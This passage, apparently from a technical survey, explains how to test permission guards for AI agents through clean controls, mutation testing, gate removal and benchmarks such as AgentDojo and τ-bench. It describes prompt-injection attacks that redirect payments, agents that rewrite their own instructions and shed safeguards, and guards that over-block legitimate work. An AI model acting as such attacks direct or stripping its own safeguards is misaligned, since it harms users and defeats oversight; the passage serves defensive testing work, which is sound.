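Each prohibition stopped the requests that shared its vocabulary and had no clear effect on the others. Either prohibition could have scored perfectly on a test with only one kind of request. A guard that searches for fixed patterns may have the same weakness, so at least some violating cases should come from people who have not seen the patterns.

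Madatha's results also show why each check needs its own clean control. The 237 valid definitions prove that the permission check does not reject every definition, but they give no evidence about the list of forbidden patterns, which screens commands while the agent works. The conformance results include no harmless command that the list allowed, so a version that blocked every command would also have caught 20 out of 20.

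### Test suites that reject correct programs

A software test suite acts as a guard when it decides whether to accept a program. Language models now write many such suites, and *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how well they write them. For 164 short programming problems from the HumanEval+ benchmark, the researchers collected 1,560 programs that passed a demanding set of reference tests and 904 that failed. The correct programs serve as clean controls and the wrong ones as violating cases.

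Test suites written by four Qwen models rejected 94% to 98% of the wrong programs, but they also rejected 58% to 81% of the correct ones. A tester who tried them only on wrong programs would have thought they were excellent. For one of the models, 115 of 164 suites ran properly but rejected the reference solution, because the model had worked out the wrong answer for an input it chose.

Chen and colleagues tried a simple remedy. They trusted a suite only if it accepted one program already known to be correct, which gave each suite a single clean control.

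| Model that wrote the suites | Correct programs rejected, all suites | Suites that passed the control | Correct programs rejected by those suites | Wrong programs rejected by those suites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 67% | 35% | 4% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81% | 20% | 5% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 71% | 27% | 3% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 58% | 39% | 1% | 92% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 79% | 21% | 1% | 77% |
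| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 13% | 0% | 86% |
| Mistral 7B | 95% | 5% | 0% | 54% |

Chen and colleagues summarise this as a fall in false rejections from 58–92% to at most 5%, although the detailed figure for Mistral before the control is 95%. A major drawback was that between 61% and 95% of the suites failed the control and had to be discarded.

A single correct program worked far better as a control here than the zero-failure formula would suggest, because most suites rejected almost every correct program and the rest rejected almost none. One control would not be enough for a guard that over-blocks only one type of action, such as the baggage gate in the airline study.

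Some suites that accepted every program, right or wrong, also passed the control. For Mistral, only about eight suites passed, and a quarter of those were of this kind.

The choice of correct programs also affected the result. Qwen models had written the original pool, so suites by Qwen models checked programs in a familiar style. Chen and colleagues collected another 1,781 correct programs from three other model families. In one set of suites by Qwen2.5 14B that had passed the control, the false rejection rate rose from 1.0% to 6.4%. A guard tester could likewise underestimate false rejections if the clean controls all come from the people who wrote the rules.

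These models wrote each suite in one attempt, without extended reasoning. In a smaller test on 80 problems, Claude Opus 4.8's suites accepted 49% of correct programs without reasoning and 79% with it. Reasoning did not raise this share for GPT-5.1. Better models may therefore need the control less, but the GPT-5.1 result is a reason to keep it.

A failed suite can often be repaired instead of discarded. Chen and colleagues ran the reference solution on the inputs in each failed suite and replaced the wrong expected answers with its outputs. For Qwen2.5 14B, this raised the share of usable suites from 21% to 69%. The repaired collection rejected 3.6% of correct programs and still caught 95% of wrong ones.

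Both the control and the repair require a program known to be correct, which may not exist when the task is to write one. A known-correct example is easier to get for the refund guard, because any request that staff have checked against the written policy can serve as one.

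## What happens when one rule is removed on purpose

A suite of violating cases can look thorough and still pass when one of the guard's rules doesn't work. In *mutation testing*, the tester looks for such gaps by disabling a rule on purpose and checking whether any test fails.

### The procedure and its score

1. Run all the tests on the unmodified guard and confirm that they pass.
2. Disable one rule, so that it can no longer deny anything.
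3. Run the tests again and record whether any of them fails.
4. Restore the rule and repeat with the next one.

If a test fails in step 3, the tests have *killed* the mutant. If they all pass, the mutant has *survived*. The result is a score:

mutation score = mutants killed / (mutants made − mutants excluded)

The tester may exclude only mutants that no possible proposal could expose.

The refund guard has five rules, so it has five such mutants. The single-condition suite detects all five, while the suite in which every case breaks two conditions detects none.

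The clean control kills none of these mutants, because removing a rule that can only deny never causes a new denial. The tester still needs it in step 1 to catch a guard that denies everything because it has lost its order database. Disabling one rule in such a guard changes no decision, since the other rules still deny every case. All five mutants would survive, and the tester might well misread the score of zero as a sign that five tests are missing.

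A mutant can survive for several reasons. The simplest is a missing test, which the tester can write. The removed rule may also be redundant because another rule denies the same proposals, as when the ownership rule already denies refunds for orders that do not exist. Or the rule may be unreachable, as when a check for negative amounts runs only after an earlier step has rejected them. An unreachable rule can be deleted or excluded from the score. A redundant rule needs more thought because it may be a useful backup.

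### Origins in access-control policies

Mutation testing began with ordinary programs in the 1970s. Martin and Xie adapted it to access policies written in XACML in *A Fault Model and Mutation Testing of Access Control Policies* (2007). They distinguished typing errors, such as "demo5" for "demo:5", from errors in a policy's logic. Each mutant was a copy of the policy with one change, and a request killed the mutant if the copy and the original returned different decisions for it. They also used an analysis tool to find some of the mutants that no request can kill because they behave exactly like the original.

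One of their examples is a policy for a single stored document. Its first rule denies access to three named users, and its second permits everyone else. Reversing the decision of one rule at a time gives two mutants. The first mutant lets the three users in, so a request from any of them kills it. The second is a deny-all guard because it denies every request the policy covers, so only a request that the policy should permit can kill it.

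*Mutation Analysis for Security* (2013) describes similar changes, and one that adds a rule to test the default decision, which applies when no rule matches a request. If a policy denies by default, deleting a rule that denies may change nothing, because the default then applies.

Later work used mutants to compare ways of choosing tests. In 2018, Xu and colleagues found that tests that only trigger every rule are far from adequate for finding most faults, whereas MC/DC tests, which include the single-condition suite, did very well. Shrestha (2018), in *Strong Mutation-Based Test Generation of XACML Policies*, also ranked MC/DC highest among coverage-based methods, but MC/DC did not score well on every policy. Xu, Shrestha and Shen (2020), in *Automated Strong Mutation Testing of XACML Policies*, reported low MC/DC scores for several policies and achieved perfect scores with tests generated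 from the mutants themselves. Xu, Shrestha and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Theory on Testing XACML Policies*, found that each of five methods always reveals some types of fault and never reveals others.

These results are older and cover only one policy language, XACML, whose policies can be more complicated than five conditions joined by "and". The results are a good reason to measure a suite on the guard it is meant to test instead of trusting the method that produced it.

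### A verifier with 112 refusals

In August 2026, Hill tested his own verifier this way. The verifier accepts or refuses bundles of evidence for claims about AI agents. It refuses a bundle if, for example, a file has changed or a headline number does not match the data. The code contained 112 statements that each recorded a reason for refusal. A script replaced these statements one at a time with an instruction that does nothing. After each replacement, it ran 114 software tests and ran the verifier on one valid bundle and 16 tampered bundles.

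At least one check failed for 37 of the 112 deletions, a score of 0.330. Hill had not established that an input could reach the deleted code in each of the other 75 cases, so some of it may have been unreachable. Later work on the code found few such cases. One refusal could never run because an earlier check always caught the same malformed file, and three other lines could run only if a file became unreadable between two reads.

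Hill had written the 16 tampered bundles to prove that the verifier could refuse. On their own, they caught 10 of the 112 deletions. They could not have caught more than 16, because each bundle can catch at most one deletion. If only one statement refuses a bundle, the bundle gets through only when that statement is deleted. If two statements would each refuse it, deleting either one still leaves the other to refuse it, which is masking again. The valid bundle caught none of the deletions, for the same reason that the clean refund kills none of the five mutants.

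Hill had also found four ways to get a false bundle accepted. In one, he capitalised some severity labels in the failed cases of a security report, for example changing "critical" to "Critical". The verifier did not recognise the new labels and gave those cases no weight, so a vulnerability score of 0.45 became 0. Hill fixed all four defects and added a tampered bundle for each. He then wrote 75 tests, one for each deletion that had originally gone unnoticed.

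| Stage | Refusal statements counted | Deletions caught | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the four fixes | 112 | 37 | 0.330 |
| After the four fixes | 119 | 39 | 0.328 |
| After one test per unnoticed deletion | 119 | 112 | 0.941 |
| A later version, after further tests | 143 | 143 | 1.000 |

The fixes closed four real holes, but the checks still caught the deletion of 37 of the original 112 statements, the same number as before. The fixes also required seven new refusal statements, and the checks caught the deletion of only two of them. This is to be expected, since a test for a known defect exercises only the rules involved in that defect.

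The jump to 0.941 is less impressive than it looks because each new test required an exact list of refusal reasons, so it was bound to fail once its statement was removed. The two approaches also took very different amounts of work, with four fixes in one and 75 tests in the other. Still, the exercise showed that almost all of these refusals had an input that could trigger them, which nobody had known before.

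At one point the score fell from 1.000 to 0.972 because Hill had added twelve refusals for a new type of bundle and the tests missed four deletions. An automatic check now fails any version of the code that scores below 0.99. It is quick to run, as testing all 143 deletions took less than six minutes on a desktop-class chip.

Hill showed that moving four refusals into one shared function leaves a single statement to delete. Any test that exercises one of the four then kills the mutant made by deleting that statement, so the score can rise while the tests cover less. The script now stops if the number of statements differs from the expected number.

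A perfect score does not mean that the verifier is correct, because the test can only delete rules that exist. One of Hill's four forgeries exploited a missing rule. After the score had reached 1.000, an outside engineer found that the verifier accepted a bundle that contained a link to a file elsewhere on the computer in place of one of its files. Finding such an omission requires comparing the verifier's rules with the written policy.

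All these figures come from one author measuring one system with bundles from his own projects. They do not indicate what share of rules goes untested in other guards.

### When the measuring tool passes without measuring

Hill recorded seven occasions when his own tools reported success without measuring anything. In the one that made the results look best, the first mutation run after the four fixes scored 119/119. Two tests were already failing before the script deleted anything, so the test run failed for every mutant. The script then counted every mutant as caught, an error that step 1 of the procedure is meant to prevent.

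Another time, a script reported that the verifier had refused all 16 tampered bundles, although the verifier had never started. The script counted any error as a refusal. The same thing happened months later because of a wrong file path, but this time the script also submitted the valid bundle, and that bundle's failure exposed the problem.

Copying the project to a Windows computer caused a subtler failure. With common default settings, the copying software changed the line endings in text files, so their digital fingerprints no longer matched. The verifier still refused all 20 tampered bundles then in the collection, but for 14 of them it no longer gave the reason the bundle was meant to trigger. A script that checked only for refusal would have reported complete success, even though the valid bundle failed here too.

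A tester can check the mutation script itself by giving it an unchanged copy of the guard as a "mutant". This mutant has to survive. If the script reports it as killed, the script's other results can't be trusted.

### Removing one gate from a working agent

A developer can remove a rule and, instead of rerunning tests, measure how the whole agent performs. Reddy and colleagues did this with their airline gates. With four gates in place, an agent running on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, completed 42.0% of its runs correctly, compared with 29.6% without them. A second series of runs gave almost the same gain. The gates could raise success because a forbidden change left the database in the wrong state, so the run counted as a failure. Of the 31 additional successes, 25 were on tasks where a gate had denied something.

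The researchers removed one gate at a time from a set of five (the original four plus a candidate for basic-economy tickets) to find out which gates were responsible. The table counts a denial as correct if the reference solution also avoids the action.

| Gate | Denials | Correct denials | Change in success without the gate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation eligibility | 161 | 161 | −2 |
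| Read a record before changing it | 90 | 70 | +3 |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 2 | +3 |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | +6 |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | +4 |

Reddy and colleagues conclude that the cancellation gate produced almost all of the gain, since it was the only one whose removal lowered success. The removal figures are weak evidence for this, because success fell by only two points and the researchers give no margins of error for the removals. The 95% interval for the 12.4-point gain from all four gates ran from 4.0 to 21.2 points, so changes of two to six points could easily be due to chance. The gate's 161 correct denials are better evidence. So are the results of a task in which the customer gives false information to obtain a forbidden cancellation. The agent solved it in 16 of 16 runs with the gates and in at most 1 of 16 without them.

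All nine of the passenger-count gate's denials were correct, yet task success went up when the researchers removed the gate. The rise may be noise, and even a real one would not justify dropping the gate, because the airline forbids changes to the number of passengers.

Removing one gate can also understate its contribution if another gate denies the same action. For example, one gate requires the agent to read a record before making any change to it, including a cancellation. That gate could stop some forbidden cancellations even when the cancellation gate is missing. Testing for this requires removing both gates.

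### Removing two protections at once

In *Metis*, Yu (2026) removed two protections together but not either one alone. Metis is software that sits between a language model and the tools it uses. When an agent starts a helper agent, Metis gives the helper a permission gate and a shortened list of tools. With both protections in place, Metis blocked an unauthorised action and hid all five tools that the helper could have used to escape its limits. Without them, the action went through and the helper could see all five tools.

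The shortened list presumably accounts for the hidden tools, but the experiment leaves open which protection blocked the action. Four different explanations fit the result:

| Protections in place | Only the gate works | Only the tool list works | Either is enough | Both are necessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | blocked | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| Tool list only | goes through | blocked | blocked | goes through |
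| Gate only | blocked | goes through | blocked | goes through |
| Neither | goes through | goes through | goes through | goes through |

Yu ran only the first and last rows, which are the same under every explanation, so the result would not have changed even if the gate had not been working. Yu acknowledges that the individual effects remain unknown. Running the two middle rows would show which explanation is correct.

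Removing one rule at a time can also mislead. If either of two rules is enough to block an action, removing just one never lets the action through, and both may look useless. When mutants survive, a tester can therefore remove the corresponding rules in pairs. If a test fails only when both rules are gone, either rule is enough to pass it. If the pair also survives, the tester is probably missing a test, or a third rule is also blocking the action. The seven survivors Hill had left at a score of 0.941 make only 21 pairs, but the original 75 make 2,775.

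Yu also tested whether the permission gate decides correctly however an action reaches it. An agent can change a file with a built-in tool, a shell command, an alias for another tool, a tool connected directly through MCP (a standard protocol for external tools), or an MCP tool connected through a plugin. Yu submitted one authorised and one unauthorised action by each of these five routes. All ten decisions were correct, whereas a gate that denied everything would have got five right.

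Testing an authorised action on each route matters because a fault can affect only one route. If plugin tools had lost their permissions, a clean control that used the built-in tool would still have passed. But the test only checked the gate's decisions and executed no actions, so it could not have revealed a route where actions run before the gate has decided.

### Safeguards that hide each other's loss

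Redundant protections become a problem when somebody removes them one after another. *Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) studies agents that rewrite their own instructions to perform better. An *acceptance gate* compares the old and new instructions on a batch of tasks to determine whether to keep the edit. Unlike a guard, the gate evaluates edits rather than actions, and the safeguards in the study were written instructions that the model could ignore.

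In the main experiment, an agent used apps on behalf of several people. Some of its notes contained a working login that belonged to the wrong person. Four safeguards were meant to keep the agent from using it: one labelled each note with its owner, one told the agent to compare a login with the requester's own, one told it to check the account after logging in, and one was a general warning. So and colleagues measured harm for all 16 combinations of these safeguards, including none at all. They called a combination *protected* if the agent misused a login in at most 5% of runs. The *margin* of a protected combination T is the smallest number of deletions that ends the protection:

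m(T) = min { |T \ T′| : T′ ⊆ T and h(T′) > 0.05 }

Here T′ is what remains after the deletions, |T \ T′| is the number of safeguards deleted, and h is the rate of harm.

With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the agent's model, either the owner labels or the comparison of logins was enough on its own. The full set of safeguards had a margin of 2. Deleting one safeguard caused new harm in 1.6% of runs when the rest still gave protection, and in 42.2% when the deletion ended the protection. About four tasks in a batch of 40 could reveal harm, so even checking all four would detect a deletion that left protection in place only about 6% of the time.

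The researchers ran 411 improvement loops with ten acceptance rules. In most loops, a program proposed deleting one randomly chosen safeguard in each of eight rounds. The table gives the results for five rules, with six loops each. The last column shows the rate of misuse when a weaker model, Qwen3-30B, used the final instructions.

| The gate keeps an edit if | Loops that lost protection | Average final margin | Misuse with the weaker model |
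|---|---|---|---|
| the agent solves more tasks | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 48% |
| it solves more, with no new harm in the batch | 1 of 6 | 0.83 | 40% |
| it solves more and passes 120 extra harm runs | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 21% |
| it solves more and stays protected after losing any one safeguard | 0 of 6 | 1.33 | 4% |
| the improvement is statistically significant | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 0.4% |

Every loop stayed protected in the 120 extra runs, but five of the six ended with a margin of 1. These instructions were safe with DeepSeek but much less safe with the weaker model, Qwen3-30B, which relied mainly on the owner labels. The comparison is somewhat extreme because Qwen3-30B solved only about 5% of the ordinary tasks. With two stronger models, instructions from the significance rule and those from the other rules differed by only 2.5 percentage points.

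The significance rule did best here because deleting a safeguard barely affected how many tasks the agent solved. In a second environment, agents had to delete outdated entries from a simulated computer system in at most three steps. The safeguards used up steps, so DeepSeek solved 30% of the harmless tasks with all four safeguards and 100% with none. Deleting safeguards now brought real improvements, and 7 of 12 loops under the significance rule lost protection.

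A larger batch made this worse. So and colleagues adjusted one safeguard so that it lowered task success by 15 percentage points. With 20 tasks per batch, all six loops stayed protected. With 40 tasks, all six lost protection, because the gate had enough data to confirm that deleting the safeguard raised task success. More data improves a gate's estimate of task success but does not protect anything the gate leaves out of its score.

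The rule in the fourth row is the closest to mutation testing. It removes each remaining safeguard in turn and rejects the edit if any removal leads to harm. It kept every loop in the second environment protected, but task success fell by 35 percentage points. The rule checks only for whole safeguards, not their wording. When a language model was free to rewrite the text, the rule accepted edits that weakened the comparison of logins in all three loops.

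The alternative is to prevent the process that edits the instructions from changing the safeguards. In four loops with free rewriting, So and colleagues reset the safety text after every edit. The misuse rate was zero with DeepSeek and 1.9% with the weaker model, and the agents solved more tasks than under any other rule tested with free rewriting. One agent's instructions still gained a tip against "extra profile/account checks", in a part that the researchers had not frozen.

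Most of the 411 loops had planted deletions, so they measure how acceptance gates respond to pressure, not how often real agents lose their safeguards. The researchers registered 177 predictions in advance. Of these, 113 held, 49 failed, and the rest held in part or could not be scored.

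## How agent benchmarks expose guards that block too much

Agent benchmarks test a guard with tasks that other people wrote, whereas mutation testing shows whether a developer's own tests would detect a broken rule. A benchmark gives an agent tools and ordinary tasks, and a security benchmark also plants an attacker's instructions in material the agent has to read. If no attack succeeds, the agent may have ignored the attacker, or the guard may have denied so much that the agent got nothing done.

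Benchmark designers have been adding checks for systems that are safe only because they do nothing. ToolEmu (2023), which tests agents with simulated tools, included an agent that takes no action. XSTest (2023) supplied safe prompts that look unsafe. AgentDojo (2024) reported *utility*, the share of ordinary tasks completed, separately from the *attack success rate*. A 2025 audit of agent benchmarks found that a do-nothing agent passed some tasks on τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark that Khan used. τ-bench checks the final state of a database, so an agent that never changes anything can pass a task where the right response is to refuse the customer.

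AgentDojo has the same weakness. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *AJAR* that five of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks count as complete before the agent makes any calls. A deny-all guard would therefore score 31% for utility on those tasks.

### Asking about calls the agent never made

An ordinary benchmark run tests a guard only on the calls the agent happens to propose. Sharma and colleagues instead submitted calls to the guard directly. They took the reference solution for each of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, replayed it up to some point, proposed a next call, and recorded whether the guard permitted it. They knew in advance whether it should, because of how they had built the call.

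In one task, a user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment. The correct call changes the amount of scheduled payment 7 to 1,200. An attacker's call uses the same tool to redirect payment 6 to a different account. Other test calls set the rent to a wrong amount, read the wrong file or check the account balance.

Of the 10,471 tests, 9,039 proposed a call the task did not need, which the guard should deny. Another 339 proposed a call the task required. The remaining 1,093 proposed a legitimate call that was not essential at that point. The tests are stricter than most policies, since a guard loses marks for permitting a harmless balance check. AgentDojo's checks confirm only 27% of the labels, and the rest depend on how the researchers built the calls.

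To stop harmless reads from dominating the result, Sharma and colleagues weighted each unneeded call by the damage it could do. Their *leakage* score is

leakage = Σ w(c) over unneeded calls permitted / Σ w(c) over all unneeded calls,

where the weight w(c) is 1 for a reversible read or draft and rises to 27 for an irreversible action that affects money or another person. A deny-all guard has a perfect leakage score of zero, so they also counted the tasks for which a guard permitted every required call. They left out the five tasks that are complete at the start, which left 92.

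The table gives four reference guards, then four published ones that used Claude Sonnet 5 to make or prepare their decisions.

| Guard | Leakage | Tasks with every required call permitted (of 92) | Attacks permitted (of 609) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denies everything | 0.000 | 0 | 0 |
| Permits everything | 1.000 | 92 | 609 |
| Checks only the tool's name | 0.355 | 92 | 99 |
| Exact list of tools and arguments | 0.002 | 71 | 1 |
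| Permission Assistant | 0.081 | 82 | 25 |
| CaMeL | 0.090 | 37 | 16 |
| Progent | 0.103 | 70 | 34 |
| AC4A | 0.111 | 47 | 46 |

CaMeL, which tracks where each piece of data came from, permitted the fewest attacks of the four published guards. It also denied at least one required call in 55 of the 92 tasks (middle column). That column has some error, because even a list written from the benchmark's reference answers denied at least one required call in 21 tasks.

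The rent payment is a small example of the problem. Sharma and colleagues proposed the correct amount and three wrong ones for it.

| Guard and deciding model | Correct amount | Three wrong amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant, either model | permits | denies all |
| Progent, either model | permits | permits all |
| CaMeL, either model | denies | denies all |
| AC4A with Sonnet 5 | permits | permits all |
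| AC4A with Haiku 4.5 | denies | denies all |

CaMeL and Permission Assistant both denied every wrong amount. With a smaller model, AC4A went from allowing every amount for this payment to denying every amount. A test with only the wrong amounts would have recorded that change as an improvement from zero to three correct decisions.

The researchers also ran agents on the ordinary tasks with each guard in place. Progent and AC4A had almost the same leakage, with a difference well within the margin of error. Yet agents completed 87.6% of tasks under Progent and 50.5% under AC4A. Without a guard, they completed about 86% to 88%.

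A modest rate of wrong denials can make many tasks fail because one denial may be enough to stop a task. CaMeL permitted 70% of the required calls in an average task, but permitted all of them in only 40% of tasks. If a guard denied one required call in ten at random, a task with five required calls would have all five permitted only 59% of the time.

A guard that changes its policy during a task can also permit a legitimate call at one point and deny it at another. Progent, which updates its policy as the agent works, did this with 16 calls, even though both points belonged to valid ways of doing the task. A tester should therefore submit each clean control to such a guard at several points.

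### Fewer violations or less activity

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, checked whether their guard reduced violations only by making the agent less active. Their system uses a language model to turn a written policy into fixed rules, which then run without a model. The policy said to authenticate the user before any action, and one of the first, unchecked rules blocked all tools until the user was authenticated. This included the two lookup tools that perform authentication, so in practice the rule denied everything. Before rules go into use, an automatic check looks for such deadlocks and repairs or rejects the rules that cause them.

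Yu and colleagues tested the finished guard on airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. They counted every change the agent made to the data and checked each one against hand-written policy rules. The table also includes the number of compliant changes, calculated as the total minus the violations.

| | Airline, no guard | Airline, guard | Retail, no guard | Retail, guard |
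|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 250 | 250 | 456 | 456 |
| Changes made | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Changes per conversation | 1.41 | 0.46 | 1.34 | 1.28 |
| Violations | 234 | 3 | 188 | 40 |
| Compliant changes | 119 | 113 | 423 | 542 |
| Tasks passed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Tasks passed with no violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

On the retail tasks, the agent was almost as active with the guard as without it, so inactivity cannot explain the drop from 188 violations to 40. Compliant changes even increased, most likely because the guard made the agent ask for confirmation before changes it would otherwise have made without asking. The confirmation rule accounted for 84% of the guard's retail denials.

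On the airline tasks, the agent made only a third as many changes. Nearly all the missing changes were violations, and the number of compliant changes stayed almost the same, so the drop was not a sign of over-blocking. The share of tasks passed also rose, as it did with the airline gates that Reddy and colleagues built.

The retail result depends on how one reads the confirmation rule. In the main figures, each change needs a separate confirmation. If one "yes" can cover several changes the agent announced together, 47.1% of the unguarded retail conversations pass without a violation, and the guard's gain nearly disappears. The airline gain holds under either reading.

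On the airline tasks, a second model, Llama 3.3 70B, made 28 changes in 250 conversations with the guard, down from 413 without it, yet its pass rate rose from 22.8% to 46.8%. That is 117 successful conversations, and because there were only 28 changes, at least 89 of those conversations included none. A guard that denied every change might therefore have done nearly as well. Testing one would show how much of the 46.8% depends on permitting the right changes.

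### Checking whether denials were justified

Yu and colleagues also replayed the unguarded conversations and compared the guard's denials with those of the hand-written rules. The rules denied all 228 calls that the guard denied on the airline tasks, and 153 of the 159 that it denied on the retail tasks.

This agreement overstated the guard's accuracy. A frontier language model reviewed a sample of the denials with the full policy, which led to the discovery of four airline denials that were clearly wrong. The customers held basic-economy tickets and wanted a better cabin on the same flights, which the policy allows. The hand-written rules misread the policy in the same way, so comparing the two sets of rules could not have revealed the error. The rules had also counted ten such cabin changes as violations by the unguarded agent.

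Another check uses past successes as clean controls. Before a new rule takes effect, the system replays conversations in which the unguarded agent completed its task, and flags the rule if it would have denied at least 90% of the calls to any one tool. During development, this check caught a rule that denied 47 of 49 calls to a tool for requesting payment.

The 90% line is lenient. It did not flag the finished airline guard, which would have denied five of the six bookings in successful conversations. But a lower line could flag a guard for correct denials, because successful conversations can still contain violations. Of the 239 retail conversations that passed without a guard, 52 contained a violation.

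On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the guard reduced the attack success rate from 46.5% to zero, but utility without attacks fell from 79.2% to 70.8%. Part of that drop comes from a rule that permits payments only to people the user has named or paid before. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill whose account number appears only in the bill itself. The guard stops an attacker who plants a different number, but it also denies the real payment. Across AgentDojo, utility fell by as much as 76 points where legitimate work had the same form as an attack.

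### Letting every denied write through

Another way to judge denials is to find out what would have happened without them. Liu (2026), in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, did this with recorded runs of AgentDojo tasks. Two guards used the same list of permissions, which Liu derived from the benchmark's reference solutions. An agent could read anything but change data only in the ways the reference solution did.

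Only one of the two models in the first study ever attempted an attacker's goal. The guards denied all ten of its calls that served such a goal. They also denied 40 other changes, mostly because a date or time, title or channel name was different. In 13 sessions, the guarded agent failed a task that it had completed in the matching session without a guard.

A follow-up with three more models had no attempted attacks, even without a guard, but the guards still denied 191 changes. In sessions without planted instructions, agents completed 68 of 69 tasks with no guard, 60 of 68 with one guard and 59 of 67 with the other.

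The two studies together produced 241 denied changes, of which only ten served an attacker's goal. Liu found that the others were not trivial variations, such as a capital letter or an extra space. Looser rules for formats, city names and capital letters would have changed none of the 241 decisions. In 219 cases, the denied change differed in substance from the reference solution, and only one would have had the same effect.

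Liu then replayed the runs with a setting that approves everything, which let through all 241 changes. This changed what happened in 110 of the 655 recorded runs, and Liu followed each of those runs to the first decision that differed. All 110 changes took effect without a tool error, and four of them completed an attacker's goal.

The replay works as a guard-off control, but it doesn't show that the guards were right to stop the other 106 changes. A reference solution is one acceptable way to do a task, and a meeting with a different title may suit the user just as well. Liu notes that a mismatch with the reference proves neither an attack nor a legitimate alternative. A person would have to read each request to decide which it was.

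### Moving the threshold

Many guards can be made stricter with a single setting. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect for a guard that rates each proposed call from 0 (pass) to 4 (block), where 2 means that someone should verify the call. In the main test, only a rating of 4 stopped a call. The paper then rescored the same ratings as if every rating of 2 or higher had stopped the call.

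The test had 535 episodes with a violation and 535 without. An episode can contain several calls. Every violation used a tool that the policy permits, so a guard could not succeed by blocking certain tools.

| Guard | Blocks from | Violating episodes missed (of 535) | Legitimate episodes blocked (of 535) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | level 4 | 105 (19.6%) | 19 (3.6%) |
| Before training | level 2 | 17 (3.2%) | 78 (14.6%) |
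| After training | level 4 | 44 (8.2%) | 40 (7.5%) |
| After training | level 2 | 16 (3.0%) | 67 (12.5%) |

With the lower threshold, the untrained guard stopped 88 more violating episodes but also blocked 59 more legitimate ones. Counting only the misses would make this look like a sixfold improvement, although the guard was no better at telling violating episodes from legitimate ones.

The same effect can make one training method look better than another. Shang and colleagues trained two versions of the guard, one on a fixed collection of attack strategies and one on a collection that grew. When only a rating of 4 blocked a call, the version trained on the growing collection missed 44 violating episodes and the other missed 58. Most of the difference came from calls that the fixed-collection version had rated 2. When a rating of 2 also blocked a call, that version missed one fewer episode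 than the other. Training on the growing collection had mainly made the guard more likely to give the top rating.

Comparing guards requires both the rate of missed violations and the rate of blocked legitimate episodes. Phi-4, a small open model, and Clef-Flash, a decision model, missed similar shares of violating episodes (15.0% and 13.5%), but Phi-4 blocked 28.4% of legitimate episodes and Clef-Flash blocked 12.1%.

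Task length also affects the over-blocking figure. On an outside benchmark whose recorded runs contain about 15 calls each, the trained guard blocked at least one call in 12 of 18 harmless runs. Eighteen runs are too few for a precise rate, but a high one is not surprising, because a guard that wrongly blocks 7% of calls at random would interrupt 66% of runs of that length. An over-blocking rate that looks acceptable per call can therefore be too high per task.

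A policy for answering approval prompts works like a threshold too. Liu ran a scripted test with 18 attacks and 25 legitimate workflows. When the operator approved every prompt, 11 attacks succeeded and 24 workflows finished. When the operator declined all high-risk prompts, 3 attacks succeeded but only 14 workflows finished. Youden's J was almost the same under both policies, at 0.35 and 0.34. One attack could not be tested under the second policy because it repeated an approved action, and the operator had declined the original.

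The two guards that checked specific permissions stopped all 18 attacks and let all 25 workflows finish. In that test, a guard could therefore stop every attack without over-blocking, although Liu had built the cases around the properties that these guards enforce.

Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *CTO*, reports a similar trade-off for a small model trained for security work. The model can answer a question with a quick classification or by generating text. On AgentDojo, using text generation alone, it completed 23 of 32 ordinary tasks and let 16 of 64 attacks succeed. Adding the classifier cut successful attacks to 4 but also cut completed tasks to 13. Without the classifier, a larger model in the same family completed 29 tasks and let 7 attacks succeed.

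### Scores that combine safety and usefulness

Because two numbers are harder to rank than one, some evaluations combine them. The simplest method is to average the share of attacks stopped and the share of tasks completed. Consider three guards, each tested on 100 tasks that contain an attack:

| Guard | Attacks stopped | Tasks completed | Average | Attack stopped and task completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
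| Deny-all | 100 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Restrictive | 100 | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| Moderate | 60 | 55 | 57.5 | 45 |

Ranked by average score, the restrictive guard comes first, and a deny-all guard gets half the maximum score. The last column counts a case only if the agent both resisted the attack and did its work. By that measure, the moderate guard comes first and the deny-all guard scores zero.

Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPermit*, use a score of the second kind, which they call *Secure-Usable*. For case i, let Uᵢ be 1 if the agent completed the user's task and Aᵢ be 1 if the attack succeeded. With N cases, the score is

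Secure-Usable = Σ Uᵢ(1 − Aᵢ) / N.

In one study, the guard used a language model to answer five fixed questions about each proposed call, such as whether its details matched the user's request. Fixed rules then turned the answers into a decision. Each model was tested on 7,545 cases with an attack, taken from AgentDojo and AgentDyn, an extension of AgentDojo with more open-ended tasks.

| Model | Guard | Attacks succeeded | Tasks completed | Secure-Usable |
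|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | none | 26.5% | 62.4% | 50.9% |
| Qwen3 235B | MetaPermit | 0.0% | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | none | 2.9% | 62.8% | 61.5% |
| MetaPermit on MiniMax M2.7 | MetaPermit | 0.1% | 53.9% | 53.9% |

The task-completion score exposes guards that are safe because the agent fails at its tasks. When Ma and colleagues ran CaMeL with two models on the three AgentDyn suites, the attack success rate was between 0% and 0.8%, but the agent completed no tasks with either model.

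Secure-Usable can be too lenient on an agent that blocks too little. With Qwen3, the unguarded agent scored slightly higher than the guarded one, even though more than a quarter of the attacks on it succeeded. Like Youden's J, the score gives both kinds of failure equal weight, so it cannot replace the attack success rate.

The overall figures also hide where the guard blocks too much. With Qwen3, the agent completed 45% to 69% of tasks on the three AgentDyn suites without a guard, but only 9% to 19% with MetaPermit. Gains on some AgentDojo suites offset much of this loss. In the office tasks, for instance, completion rose from 65% to 77%.

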